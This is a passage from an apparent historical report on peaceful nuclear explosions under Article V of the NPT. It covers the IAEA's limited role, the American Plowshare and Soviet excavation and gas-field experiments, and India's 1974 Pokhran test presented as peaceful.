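In these years the IAEA mostly collected and spread information, as the Board had recommended. According to the IAEA, a working group that met in December 1969 proposed a series of expert panels and a bibliography. The bibliography came out in 1970 with 1,759 references. The agency held five panels, in March 1970, January 1971, November 1972, January 1975 and 1976. The first and third dealt with the physics of contained and cratering explosions, the second with industrial uses, and the fourth with actual projects, their safety and their cost.

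What the agency itself should do got less attention. The third panel's agenda set aside most of a Thursday for it, but according to the *Report on the Third IAEA Panel on "Peaceful Nuclear Explosions"*, a British account of the meeting, the chairman let the technical papers run until the middle of that afternoon.

In September 1974 the Board also asked for a separate unit to deal with peaceful explosions, which started work at the beginning of 1975 inside the Department of Technical Operations. Its job was to handle requests and compare the cost of nuclear explosions with that of other methods. *A Review of IAEA Activities Relating to PNE*, written in late 1975 by Delcoigne, a member of the unit, lists only two official requests for information since 1969, one from Romania about oil wells and one from Czechoslovakia about natural gas.

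In 1971 Madagascar inquired about using a nuclear explosion to remove a rock that obstructed a planned harbour. The IAEA approached France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, and all four were willing to send experts to judge whether this would work. The agency told Madagascar, but nothing more came of it. The episode suggests that supplier states were willing to help at the early, inexpensive stage. By late 1975 no government had asked for help with a defined project, so nobody had tested their willingness further.

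On 11 June 1975 the Board created an Ad Hoc Advisory Group on Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes. Its mandate covered procedures, law, health and safety, and economics, including comparisons with non-nuclear methods (United Nations, *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1975). The Board also wanted the group to advise, within eighteen months if possible, on the agreements that Article V required. The group first met on 30 September 1975, with 39 states present, and finished in August 1977 after five sessions.

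### The agreement nobody negotiated

Before the treaty came into force, Mexico drafted articles for the special agreement that Article V provided for, and included them in its paper for the Conference of Non-Nuclear-Weapon States in August 1968. Shaker calls this the only serious attempt to draft such an agreement. Mexico wanted an autonomous programme, either within the IAEA or elsewhere in the United Nations system. Supporters of a separate body thought that developing countries had too little weight on the IAEA's Board and that the agency would neglect peaceful explosions because it had other priorities.

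The conference had too much else to deal with and gave the draft little attention. A more modest proposal, for a special department inside the IAEA, won approval in committee but fell short of the necessary two-thirds in the full conference. Its opponents mostly thought it premature to set up a department before anyone had made progress in applying the technology. That was a reasonable objection to a department, which needs staff and a budget, but a weaker one to an agreement on terms, because suppliers and recipients can often settle terms more easily before either side knows what the service is worth.

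The treaty came into force in March 1970, and the duty to begin negotiations took effect with it. According to Shaker, governments rarely raised the special agreement before the first review conference, held in Geneva in May 1975. There Ghana, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines, Romania, Syria and Yugoslavia submitted a draft resolution calling on the three depositary governments (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which keep the treaty's official documents) to start consulting the other parties immediately on where and when to meet to conclude the agreement.

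The depositaries and their allies opposed this and insisted on leaving the matter to the IAEA. The conference adopted their position in its Final Declaration, which named the IAEA as the international body of Article V and urged it to begin considering the structure and content of the special agreement. The declaration also noted that the technology was still being developed and studied. That December the eight countries took the matter to the UN General Assembly, which adopted a resolution that mentioned their proposal and again invited the two superpowers to report any consultations they had held or planned.

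The change of forum mattered because a meeting of the parties could have adopted a text for governments to sign, whereas the IAEA's group could only advise the Board. The group was also open to any interested member of the agency, and its members included Argentina, India, Pakistan and South Africa, none of which had joined the treaty. The 1975 conference had offered explosion services to such states as well, so it made some sense to give them a say. Shaker thinks the nuclear powers made that offer because they had realized that refusing outsiders would not stop those states from building their own devices. But the change meant that the parties no longer controlled the one agreement that Article V had promised them.

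The advisory group listed principles for any future arrangement. Every state should be able to take part in the negotiations and have access to the services. Every project should be open to observation under the 1972 guidelines. Each state would keep the right to choose its own technology and consultants. Other items were questions for later: who would be liable for damage to third parties, how to settle disputes, and when a neighbouring country that an explosion might affect would have to consent. The group then described four possible legal forms for the arrangement.

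| Legal form | How it would work | Who would be bound before there was a project |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella agreement | A multilateral treaty sets the rules, with a model project agreement attached | Every state that joined |
| General principles | The Board approves a document that forms the basis of each project agreement | No supplier |
| Master agreements | Each supplier or consultant state signs a standing agreement with the IAEA | Each state that signed, for any project it took part in |
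| Memorandum of understanding | States follow agreed principles in good faith | Nobody |

Only the first was clearly the kind of agreement that Mexico had wanted. The group pointed out that somebody, perhaps the IAEA itself, would have to organise the negotiations by calling a diplomatic conference and giving it a draft. The memorandum would have been the easiest to agree on, but the group said it could encourage but not guarantee uniform practice.

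Shaker preferred the second form and doubted that a special agreement was still necessary. He argued that its main purposes were to designate an international body and define its functions. The IAEA had already taken on the role, and it could define its functions in its own documents, as it had done with observation. He was right about the procedure, but the agency's documents did not bind the suppliers. By their own terms, the observation guidelines become legally binding only when an observation agreement for a particular project enters into force. An umbrella agreement would have bound its members to common terms in advance, although none of the principles that Shaker lists would have obliged a supplier to accept a particular request.

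On 23 September 1977 the Board examined the group's report, decided to keep the subject under review and left the group available in case anyone needed it again. According to Hansard (1978), the record of the British Parliament, a member of the House of Lords asked the following January whether the report had been published. The minister replied that member governments had received it and that he had arranged for the library to get a copy. Nobody had yet worked out procedures for defining a project, carrying it out, evaluating it or closing it down.

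### Egypt's canal

One project did enter the system, Egypt's plan to generate electricity at the Qattara Depression with water from the Mediterranean. Digging the canal was the difficult part, and a West German firm financed a feasibility study that considered using nuclear explosives. Egypt's Ministry of Electricity and Energy then invited the IAEA to see the site, and a fact-finding mission visited in April and May 1976.

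The mission examined technical aspects of the scheme, including the use of nuclear explosions to dig the canal, and felt able to complete the preliminary screening under the 1974 procedures. The Director General told the advisory group that the agency had so far needed those procedures only in this case, and that they had given adequate guidance.

They had guided Egypt through the easiest stage. It would still have needed a full safety review, a supplier willing to sign and an observation agreement. Its legal claim was also weaker than it looks, because Egypt signed the treaty in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1981. In 1976 it therefore depended on the 1975 offer to states outside the treaty, which gave them no rights. The Limited Test Ban Treaty was another obstacle, because a canal needs cratering explosions.

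Shaker's account, which runs to the end of 1979, records no further IAEA step on the project after the mission's visit. In 1979 the agency completed another of its tasks, a glossary of peaceful nuclear explosions in English, French, Russian and Spanish.

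## Did peaceful nuclear explosions work?

The IAEA had few applicants partly because the supplier states had little to show them. American engineers never took peaceful explosions beyond the experimental stage. Soviet engineers regularly used several kinds at home, and some worked well enough that industrial ministries asked for more. But the successes were all contained explosions, mostly for the oil and gas industry or for surveying deep rock. Neither country managed to dig a canal or a harbour, the kinds of project that had attracted Egypt and Australia.

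### Craters in Nevada

Plowshare fired its first nuclear shot in 1961 and its last in 1973. Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, counts twelve American field experiments, six cratering and six contained, plus sixteen tests to develop special devices. Excavation had priority in the early years because it looked like the cheapest and most straightforward use.

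On 6 July 1962 the programme set off Sedan, a 104-kiloton device, 194 metres beneath the Nevada desert. The blast threw out 12 million tons of earth, left a crater about 400 metres across and 100 metres deep, and spread fallout over Nevada and Utah. Sedan showed that one explosion could move enough earth for a harbour. A canal was harder to dig because it needs a row of craters that merge into an even ditch, through hard rock as well as loose soil, with little enough fallout for the neighbours to accept.

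The engineers made progress on both problems. In the Buggy test of March 1968, they fired five 1.1-kiloton devices in a line, about 46 metres apart, to dig a trench in basalt. To reduce fallout, they worked on a device that got nearly all its energy from fusion, which leaves far less long-lived debris than fission. After nine tests between 1963 and 1970, they had a design that, used for cratering, would release less fission debris into the air than a 20-ton fission explosion. However, neutrons from the blast make some of the surrounding rock radioactive whatever the design.

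Politics slowed the experiments. According to Keiner's *Deep Cut* (2020), a history of the Central American canal plans, President Johnson postponed a cratering test called Cabriolet in 1966 for fear of breaching the Limited Test Ban Treaty and upsetting the non-proliferation talks with the Soviet Union. The negotiations that produced Article V therefore delayed work that might have shown how useful the explosions it promised would be. Cabriolet went ahead in January 1968. That December, the Schooner test, a 30-kiloton explosion in wet rock, released radioactive debris that reached Canada.

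Canada seems not to have complained officially about Schooner. *Venting from AEC Nuclear Test of December 18, 1970 (BANEBERRY)* (Keeny 1971), an internal American memorandum, described Canada's low-key report of debris from a later weapons test as the first such approach by any government except the Soviet one. Washington still approved no more cratering shots. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to fire a 170-kiloton one, Sturtevant, but the Nixon administration let the suitable weather pass in early 1970 without firing it.

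### The canal through Panama

The largest planned use was a sea-level canal to replace the Panama Canal. *Nuclear Excavation of a Sea-Level Isthmian Canal* (1964), an engineering paper, estimated that nuclear explosives could cut excavation costs by as much as 90 per cent and the total cost by about 65 per cent. That year Congress set up a five-member commission to study the canal, with a budget of up to $17.5 million. The commission spent most of its money studying two remote routes that suited nuclear excavation, Route 17 in eastern Panama and Route 25 in Colombia.

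The method would save money only if the explosion did all the digging. An army engineer, interviewed for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, recalled that it would work only if it made a clean hole, deep enough for the canal, and that the scientists "knew nothing about this". If the sides of the cut slid back in, contractors would have to dig out the debris with ordinary machines, in ground the explosion had just made radioactive.

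Surveyors then found clay shale, a weak rock that tends to slide, along much of Route 17. In March 1970 John Kelly, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's peaceful explosions division, told the canal commissioners that, according to Soviet physicists, slopes blasted in clay shale were far more stable than slopes cut by machines. Kelly found this plausible because an explosion squeezes water out of the clay. Raymond Hill, a commissioner and experienced water engineer, replied that no nuclear crater was old enough to prove anything about long-term stability. Four months later, Keiner writes, Hill rebuked his colleagues for going along with Kelly's optimism for too long.

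Officials in Panama and Colombia also rejected nuclear methods, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty was an obstacle to any large cratering project near a border. In 1966, delegates of the Guna, an indigenous people on the Panamanian route, protested when heavy equipment arrived on their coast without their consent. The commissioners avoided telling Panama about the clay shale because the United States was negotiating with Panama over the existing canal. A country that received explosion services would have depended on its supplier for much of the evidence about whether a project was sound, and in this case the supplier had a reason to withhold some of it.

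The commission reported on 1 December 1970 that the technical feasibility of nuclear excavation was unproven. It recommended digging a canal by conventional means just west of the existing one, at a cost of $2.88 billion, but this canal was never built. Several members had begun as enthusiasts for nuclear excavation. "We proved the opposite of what we expected," Hill told them that July. Their conclusion carries more weight than that of Plowshare's long-standing opponents, because they had spent five years and most of their budget trying to make the nuclear routes work.

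### A harbour for iron ore

Australia came closest to receiving a nuclear excavation from abroad. The government of Western Australia was interested from 1964, at first in using one to deepen the harbour at Geraldton. According to the State Library of Western Australia's *Operation Plowshare*, attention then moved north, where an iron ore boom and the larger ships that Japan was ordering created a need for deeper ports.

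Planners chose Cape Keraudren, about 130 kilometres north-east of Port Hedland, where Sentinel Mining wanted a port for its ore. Fairbairn, the minister responsible, announced the details in *Australian Plans for Cape Keraudren Feasibility Study* (1969). Five 200-kiloton devices, with a combined yield of one megaton, would be fired together to produce a harbour about 1,800 metres long and 400 to 490 metres wide, for ships of up to about 150,000 tons. Each device would have been nearly twice as powerful as Sedan, the largest American cratering test.

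Craig Hosmer, a congressman worried about Plowshare's slow progress, urged President Johnson to advance money for planning. According to the Manjimup-Bridgetown Times, an Australian regional newspaper, he argued that the harbour would give the Americans experience for the bigger job in Central America.

A New Zealand editorial that February, *The Instant Harbour*, found the proposal attractive as engineering but argued that some contamination of the coast was unavoidable. Blasting the basin inland and decontaminating it before letting the sea in would keep the fallout out of the water, but the cost almost ruled this out. Nobody fired the devices. The study appears to have ended because the commercial case for the mining company's port fell through, so the project never showed whether the explosion would have dug a usable harbour.

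### Gas that nobody would buy

Plowshare's contained explosions got further. Three joint experiments by government and industry tried to free natural gas from tight rock. Gasbuggy was a 29-kiloton explosion 1,292 metres beneath New Mexico on 10 December 1967. Rulison was an explosion of about 40 kilotons in Colorado in September 1969. Rio Blanco, also in Colorado, set off three 33-kiloton devices on 17 May 1973, stacked about 130 metres apart in a single hole.

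All three explosions cracked the rock as planned. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Gasbuggy, a plowshare program*, six production tests at Gasbuggy, the last in 1973, showed a production rate six to eight times the previous one. But the gas contained too much tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Tritium replaces ordinary hydrogen in the gas molecules, so a gas company can't simply filter it out. Gas from Rulison had similar problems.

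The designers of Rio Blanco built a device less than 20 centimetres wide that produced under a fifth of a gram of tritium. Even so, the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Rio Blanco Nuclear Test Site, Colorado* calls the result marginally successful and the gas too radioactive to sell. According to Nordyke, projections for commercial use had put the public's exposure at less than one per cent of natural background radiation. But customers could buy gas with no added radioactivity, and by the early 1970s few Americans would accept any added radioactivity.

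Plowshare's supporters had a reasonable case for trying. *Operation Plowshare*, an article in the trade journal *Gas* before the Rulison test, estimated that each square mile of the field held about 100 billion cubic feet of gas that companies could not produce profitably by existing methods. The field did contain gas, and a nuclear explosion released some of it.

The American Oil & Gas Historical Society's *Project Gasbuggy tests Nuclear “Fracking”* cites a Department of Energy estimate that about $82 million had been invested in the three gas tests by 1974. Selling all the recoverable gas over 25 years would have returned only 15 to 40 per cent of that, or roughly $12 million to $33 million. Experiments often lose money, so this does not prove that a mature industry would have. But Nordyke writes that the method would have been profitable only with hundreds of wells over several decades,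 which potential sponsors did not want to attempt amid growing public concern. Meanwhile, gas companies were developing hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the rock with pressurized fluid and leaves no tritium in the gas.

The savings on digging also shrank when engineers priced a specific job. In the late 1960s Arizona and the Atomic Energy Commission studied using a 15-kiloton explosion to break up rock for a dam at Clear Creek. *The Off-Site Plowshare and Vela Uniform Programs* (Beck, Edwards and King, 2011) lists the costs as $9.4 million with the nuclear explosion, $9.04 million for a thin concrete arch and $7.74 million for an ordinary rockfill dam. Some staff thought a larger dam would narrow the gap or reverse it, which is plausible because additional yield was so cheap. But the projects large enough to benefit also required the most explosive power and faced the most public resistance.

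Plowshare's budget fell from $13.7 million in 1970 to about $1 million in fiscal 1977. Most of the work had stopped by 1975, and the government formally ended the programme in 1977. The biologist Barry Commoner had already called it a "$138 million exercise in futility".

### The Soviet craters

The Soviet Union started later than the United States and worked on a larger scale. In 1958 its chief delegate at a Geneva conference on atomic energy dismissed Plowshare as a "cover" for weapons tests. Its own programme, Nuclear Explosions for the National Economy, began in 1965 and carried out its last explosions in 1988.

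Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, counts 124 Soviet peaceful explosions, and Nordyke counts 122. Totals vary because some explosions used two or three devices, and Nordyke's 122 explosions involved about 128. He also leaves out tests that developed special devices at the weapons sites. Russian geoscientists attribute another shock in the Komi region in 1982 to the programme, although the atomic energy ministry's publications do not mention it. Nordyke, a former director at Livermore, relied heavily on that ministry for results. His breakdown follows.

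| Use | Explosions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surveying deep rock with shock waves | 39 | Regular use |
| Storage caverns | 25 | Regular use, with some leaks and spills |
| Making heavy elements | 13 | Research |
| Increasing oil production | 12 | Higher output, one field contaminated |
| Excavating reservoirs, canals and dams | 10 | No large-scale use |
| Increasing gas production | 9 | One field much improved |
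| Closing runaway gas wells | 5 | Four closed |
| Other | 9 | Mostly experiments |

The programme began on 15 January 1965, when a 140-kiloton device exploded 178 metres beneath the dry bed of the Chagan river in Kazakhstan. The explosion left a crater 408 metres across that filled with spring meltwater, and the crater's raised lip dammed the river to form a second reservoir. Together the two reservoirs held about 16 million cubic metres, and they still supplied water for cattle in the 1990s.

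Chagan created the reservoir its engineers wanted, but about a fifth of its radioactive products escaped into the air. Days later, radiation on the crater's lip was roughly a million times the natural level. Decades later it was still more than a hundred times the natural level, though it fell to normal within about 150 metres. American and Japanese monitors detected debris over Japan, and the United States asked Moscow to explain. Soviet planners saw a need for more than 50 such reservoirs in dry regions, but after one smaller cratering test that October, they built none.

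Three later explosions on the Mangyshlak plateau, near the Caspian Sea, officially tested another way to make reservoirs, by letting the ground sink above a contained blast. Two left large hollows, which nobody used for water. Russian newspapers have since reported that the real purpose was to find a site for testing megaton weapons, and Nordyke thinks the history of Soviet weapons tests is consistent with that.

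The main Soviet project was a 112-kilometre canal to carry water south from the Pechora river to the Kama, and so to the Volga and the shrinking Caspian Sea. Planners wanted to blast the central 65 kilometres with several hundred nuclear devices. Preliminary estimates put the cost at a third to a half that of ordinary methods. On 23 March 1971, in a test called Taiga, they detonated three 15-kiloton devices in wet, loose ground at the southern end. The trench was 700 metres long and 340 wide, much larger than expected, but only 10 to 15 metres deep because its sides had slumped to a slope of about ten degrees.

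The ground at Taiga was not clay shale, so the test did not directly refute what Soviet physicists had told Kelly a year earlier, but it showed why Hill was right to worry about slopes. Several countries, including Sweden and the United States, detected debris from the test and protested, even though the devices were low-fission. Soviet scientists went on defending the canal at international meetings until at least 1975. Their government abandoned it in the mid-1980s, along with other river diversion schemes, mainly out of concern about the environmental effects of moving so much Arctic water south.

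### What worked underground

Soviet engineers had their clearest success using nuclear explosions to seal runaway gas wells. In December 1963 drillers lost control of a well at Urtabulak in Uzbekistan. It burned more than 12 million cubic metres of gas a day, enough to supply a city the size of St Petersburg, and nearly three years of conventional attempts failed to stop it. At that rate, the well lost about 12 billion cubic metres in total.

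The engineers drilled a slanting hole to within about 35 metres of the well, at a depth of about 1,450 metres, and lowered a 30-kiloton device into it. The explosion on 30 September 1966 squeezed the surrounding clay and pinched the well shut. The flame went out 23 seconds later. A 47-kiloton explosion closed a second well in 1968, although gas that had already leaked into the rock kept flowing for a week, and two smaller explosions worked in 1972. The fifth, in 1981, failed, perhaps because the engineers did not know exactly where the well was.

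The economic case for nuclear explosives was strong here because the job was urgent, the gas was valuable and other methods had already failed. But such emergencies are rare. American officials rejected the idea during the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. According to Nautilus' *How Nuclear Explosions Were Used to Save the Environment*, a blast might have wrecked the well without sealing it, leaving it impossible to close.

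The most common use was surveying the earth's crust. Geologists set off a contained explosion, recorded its shock waves at distant stations, and worked out the structure of the deep rock from how the waves travelled. Nuclear explosions allowed survey lines of up to several thousand kilometres, much longer than ordinary explosives allowed.

The next use was making storage caverns in thick salt, where the cavity left by an explosion can stay open and most of the debris sinks into a pool of molten salt that hardens on the floor. The Orenburg gas field, north of Kazakhstan, produced gas condensate, a valuable liquid. The condensate there contained corrosive hydrogen sulphide and would otherwise have had to be stored in expensive steel tanks. The first storage project nearby, a 2.3-kiloton explosion in 1970, made a cavity of 11,000 cubic metres that stayed in industrial use for 18 years.

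Water was the danger in these caverns, because it dissolves the salt and carries away the radioactivity. The cavern from an early test at Azgir, north of the Caspian, flooded and leaked radioactive gas that contaminated the surface. At the 1970 storage site, workers who pumped out radioactive solutions spilled enough to contaminate about 3,000 tons of soil. The clean-up began in 1993.

Explosions in oil fields also increased production. At Grachevka, in the southern Urals, output rose by about 40 per cent over earlier projections, and at another field by 60 to 80 per cent. No results were published for two further single-shot projects, so the average gain may be smaller. At the Neva gas project in Siberia, one well's output rose from between 3,000 and 5,000 cubic metres a day to more than 100,000 after a nearby explosion. Gains there were two to three times those of the American tests, probably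 because the Siberian rock was limestone and dolomite rather than mostly shale.

The Osinsky field near Perm shows how such a gain could disappear. Two explosions in 1969 raised production there by 50 to 60 per cent. But drilling into the blast zone brought contaminated water to the surface, and by 1978 radioactive caesium and strontium had appeared in nearby wells. The Russian geologist Alexander Yanshin reported that over the following decade the contamination spread to about 65 production wells and threatened a reservoir on the Kama river. Russia's atomic energy ministry describes conditions at the site more favourably but confirms that the region's refineries will not accept the oil.

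### Whether it paid

The Soviet engineers' case rests on repeated use by the gas and geology ministries, which would hardly have come back for dozens of explosions if the results had been worthless. One calculation put the value of the Neva explosions at 100 million roubles in 1980 prices, in a field where only four of forty exploratory wells had been commercially promising. Nordyke notes that most of the contained explosions released little or no radioactivity at the surface.

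That evidence is weaker than it looks. Soviet ministries did not face the market that had defeated Plowshare, in which gas customers could choose another supplier. A single ministry also made the devices, ran most of the programme and reported on the contamination. The Neva figure estimates the benefit without subtracting clean-up costs. The Russian environmentalist Alexei Yablokov argued that every peaceful use had a non-nuclear alternative and that many of the explosions had caused serious contamination. The Urtabulak well counts against his first claim, since several alternatives had failed there. But for oil, gas and storage, the Soviet record does not include a side-by-side cost comparison like the one Arizona did for its dam.

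Soviet engineers were still using contained explosions in 1987 and 1988. Their programme ended when Mikhail Gorbachev's government halted nuclear weapons tests in 1989 and extended the moratorium to civil explosions.

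## Why did India explode its own "peaceful" device in 1974?

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device beneath the Thar Desert, near Pokhran in Rajasthan, and called it a peaceful explosion. India had refused to sign the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty, and India had long claimed the right to conduct such explosions. The case for a civil purpose was weak, as the scientist who led the project eventually acknowledged. But India and Brazil also had an argument against Article V that did not depend on India's purpose for the device.

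### A service or a skill

Article V offered countries the benefits of nuclear explosions but not the knowledge to make the devices. A country that used the service would depend on its supplier for the device, the timing and, as the canal studies in Panama had shown, much of the evidence on whether a project was sound. Its own engineers would learn nothing about the device, so it would need the supplier just as much for every later project. The number of suppliers could not grow, because the treaty recognised only states that had tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. India and Brazil concluded that accepting the service meant accepting a permanent monopoly, and that they were entitled to develop civil nuclear explosives like any other technology.

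According to IDSA's *NPT@50*, an Indian study of how the government came to reject the treaty, the two points India contested hardest in the negotiations were the right to peaceful explosions and protection against nuclear attack.

India's argument about monopoly had weaknesses. A monopoly harms outsiders only if the product is worth having, and by 1974 the Americans had failed to sell any of the gas they had released with nuclear explosions. A right to develop the civil device was also a right to develop the weapon, and most governments preferred that neither they nor their neighbours have it. But India also objected to unequal treatment, which a better or cheaper service could not fix. The treaty would have bound India while leaving China free to enlarge its arsenal, and India had lost a border war to China in 1962.

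### Article 18 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco

In Latin America, a treaty supported the claim. Article 18 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which created the region's nuclear-weapon-free zone, allows the parties to carry out nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, "including explosions which involve devices similar to those used in nuclear weapons", alone or with other states. The party must tell the IAEA and the treaty's own agency in advance about the place and purpose of the explosion, the device and its source, the expected yield and any likely fallout. Both agencies may send observers.

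The same article makes this right subject to the rest of the treaty, particularly Articles 1 and 5. Article 1 bans nuclear weapons from the region. Article 5 defines a nuclear weapon as a device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled way and that has "a group of characteristics that are appropriate for use for warlike purposes". A party could therefore build a civil device only if it lacked those characteristics.

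Brazil and Argentina thought the Treaty of Tlatelolco let a party build its own peaceful nuclear explosives, and both said so on record when they signed. They cited Article 18's mention of devices similar to those used in weapons. Mexico held that Articles 1 and 5 ruled out any device that could serve as a weapon, which meant every device anyone knew how to make. The United States took Mexico's side in 1971, when it ratified a protocol in which the nuclear powers promise to respect the treaty's nuclear-weapon-free zone. It added that a supplier state could still carry out explosions for a party. It read Article 18 as a regional version of Article V, while Brazil thought Article 18 preserved the right to build such devices, which Article II of the NPT took away.

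If Brazil was right, Article 5 hardly restricts anyone, because a government need only declare a civil purpose. Mexico's reading means that the mention of devices similar to weapons covers little except explosions by an outside supplier, but it fits the treaty's purpose better. Neighbours would gain little from a nuclear-weapon-free zone whose members could all make working bombs by saying they were for excavation.

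No court ever had to choose between them, because for decades the treaty was not in force for Brazil or Argentina. It would take effect for a country only when every state in the region and all the nuclear powers had joined, unless that country waived the condition. The United Nations Treaty Series (1968) records that Brazil ratified on 29 January 1968 without waiving it. Argentina signed but did not ratify until 1994.

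In 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, closed a deep shaft that the military had apparently drilled for a nuclear test at an air force base in the Amazon. The following year Brazil and Argentina agreed with each other to give up all nuclear explosives for as long as nobody could tell civil devices from military ones. Japan and Italy had accepted the NPT on much the same condition more than twenty years earlier.

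### A reactor for peaceful purposes only

India got further than Brazil or Argentina because it already had plutonium, which it had obtained through other countries' help with civil nuclear energy. In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later known as CIRUS, at Trombay, near Bombay, as part of the Colombo Plan, an aid programme for Asia. Under the agreement, which *CIRUS Reactor* (1956) summarises, Canada paid for design and manufacture abroad and for supervising the installation, while India provided the site, labour and local materials. The United States sold 21 tons of the heavy water the reactor needed to run.

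India promised both suppliers that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier had defined a peaceful purpose. Abraham and Ramana, two academics who have written histories of the Indian nuclear programme, quote the Canadian condition, which covered the reactor "and any products resulting from its use". Those products included plutonium, which forms in the reactor's uranium fuel and which India could extract at a separate plant in Trombay.

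In June 1968, Canadian inspectors visiting the reactor were alarmed by data showing that India had left some of the fuel in it for only a short time, according to declassified American telegrams described in Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). Lightly used fuel yields the plutonium best suited to weapons, because fuel that stays in longer builds up forms of plutonium that make a bomb harder to design. The Canadians told American diplomats that India could produce up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year, about twice the amount in the Nagasaki bomb.

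This was evidence of an option but not yet of a plan, since a research reactor can discharge its fuel early for innocent reasons. Checking was difficult because CIRUS was under no international inspection. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a cable from the American embassy in New Delhi, also reported a Canadian regulator's 1972 opinion that India could easily divert enough material and pass it off as scrap or processing losses.

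In September 1970 the State Department (1970) told its embassy that developing peaceful explosives was "tantamount" to developing nuclear weapons, and that using plutonium from CIRUS for them would breach the terms of the heavy water sale. American officials gave the Indian Atomic Energy Commission a formal note saying so in Bombay on 16 November. India replied that it did not intend to make nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device.

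India's reading of "peaceful purposes" was stronger than Washington admitted. The phrase did not obviously exclude civil explosions when the suppliers wrote it into their contracts, and the United States soon afterwards started a programme of such explosions and called them peaceful. *National Security Study Memorandum 156* (1972), a secret US National Security Council study of India's nuclear plans, acknowledged part of the difficulty in a footnote. The IAEA's Statute forbids states to use the agency's help for "any military purpose", while the NPT also names other nuclear explosive devices. Those additional words were meant to close a gap that remained in India's contracts.

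The United States answered that nobody could build a nuclear explosive that was only peaceful, so a promise of peaceful use already ruled out any nuclear explosive. After the 1970 note, India could not claim that it had misunderstood its suppliers. But that warning did not change the contract, and India had never accepted the American interpretation.

### The decision to test

China tested its first nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964. Homi Bhabha, who had built up India's nuclear programme, had declared twelve days earlier that India could make a bomb within 18 months of deciding to. Battle's *India and Pakistan*, a collection of declassified American documents, describes a proposal that the US Atomic Energy Commission sent to the State Department on 23 November. The proposal aimed to raise India's scientific prestige so that the country would feel less need for a bomb. The suggested projects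 included joint Plowshare explosions, none of which took place. On 27 November Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri told parliament that Bhabha had convinced him of the case for developing nuclear devices for peaceful uses, such as digging big tunnels.

India also sought guarantees against nuclear attack. In 1967 L. K. Jha, secretary to Shastri's successor, Indira Gandhi, toured foreign capitals to ask for them. President Johnson was encouraging, but no agreement resulted, partly because India doubted that anyone would honour a guarantee in a crisis. Jha privately advised that May that India should not tie its hands permanently, with or without a guarantee. China exploded a hydrogen bomb in June. An Indian ambassador later told French officials that his government had been ready to test since 1967, but he said this after the 1974 test and may have been boasting. In May 1968 Homi Sethna, who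 directed the research centre at Trombay, told American diplomats that India would not sign the NPT "unless Mrs. Gandhi wants to commit political suicide".

Relations with Washington were at their worst in 1971, when India signed a friendship treaty with Moscow and fought a war with Pakistan, and the Nixon administration leaned towards Pakistan. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) relies on the historian George Perkovich for the chronology that followed. Perkovich dates support in principle for a device to late 1971, concentrated work on its components to the spring of 1972, and Gandhi's approval of the final preparations to September 1972. He presents this chronology as partly conjecture. The evidence may never improve much, because the planners avoided putting decisions on paper, as Raja Ramanna, the physicist who led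 the project, recalled in a documentary.

In June 1972 a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, told American analysts that India had decided to test a nuclear device and would use the Thar Desert. They discounted his report, and in August they put the chances of a test at "roughly even". The analysts judged India's motives more accurately. They thought the strongest was prestige, at home and abroad, and expected a bomb to have little military value for years because India could not deliver one to China's cities.

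The National Security Council study estimated that a simple weapons programme would cost India $10 million to $20 million a year. Missiles able to reach China's main cities would cost $2 billion to $2.75 billion, more than a year's defence budget, and would not be ready before the 1980s. A single test was therefore far cheaper than an arsenal that could deter China. The study mentioned one military use that needed no missiles, which was to place nuclear mines in the Himalayan passes that a Chinese army would have to cross.

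### The explosion of 18 May

India fired the device at 8.05 in the morning, 107 metres underground. At ten the foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, called in David Schneider, who was in charge of the American embassy that day. According to Schneider's *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*, Singh said that India wanted to keep abreast of the technology for uses such as mining and earth moving, and that it remained absolutely opposed to military use. Schneider replied that the United States did not believe anyone could tell peaceful and military uses apart.

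The test took Washington by surprise. Four months earlier, the US embassy had judged that India's economic troubles made an early test less likely. Afterwards it suggested that those troubles might have been a reason to go ahead, since Gandhi needed something to lift the national mood. Intelligence officers who reviewed the failure found that their superiors had treated the subject as a low priority.

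Indian officials put the yield at about 12 kilotons. Analysts abroad, working from seismic records, mostly estimated less, often between four and six kilotons. They also thought the crater, about 47 metres in radius and 10 metres deep, looked small for a 12-kiloton explosion. The difference would have mattered to a civil engineer, who needs to know the yield to predict how much rock a device will move.

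In January 1975 Ramanna and his colleague Rajagopala Chidambaram presented the test in Vienna to the IAEA's fourth panel on peaceful explosions. Their paper gave the official yield and treated the test as an experiment in how rock breaks and moves. The IAEA was meant to arrange explosion services, and India was one of the few states with an explosion of its own to describe to it.

The engineering case had some basis, since Soviet engineers were then using devices of similar size to make storage caverns and seal gas wells. But India's device was a plutonium fission device, the kind that the American delegation had called too dirty and too expensive for big excavation. India also carried out no more civil explosions, although one experiment could hardly have taught it how to mine or dig with them. The government announced its next nuclear tests, in 1998, as part of a weapons programme. In 1997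 Ramanna told an Indian news agency, "The Pokhran test was a bomb, I can tell you now," and added that it had not been all that peaceful.

Ramanna's words settle what the device was, but they do not show that India had already decided to build an arsenal in 1974. The government made no basic decision to produce nuclear weapons until the 1980s. Gandhi most likely wanted to show that India could make a bomb and to keep the option of making more. Describing the test as peaceful served both aims, and it gave India a defence against the charge that it had broken its promises about CIRUS, where the plutonium came from.

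### What India lost

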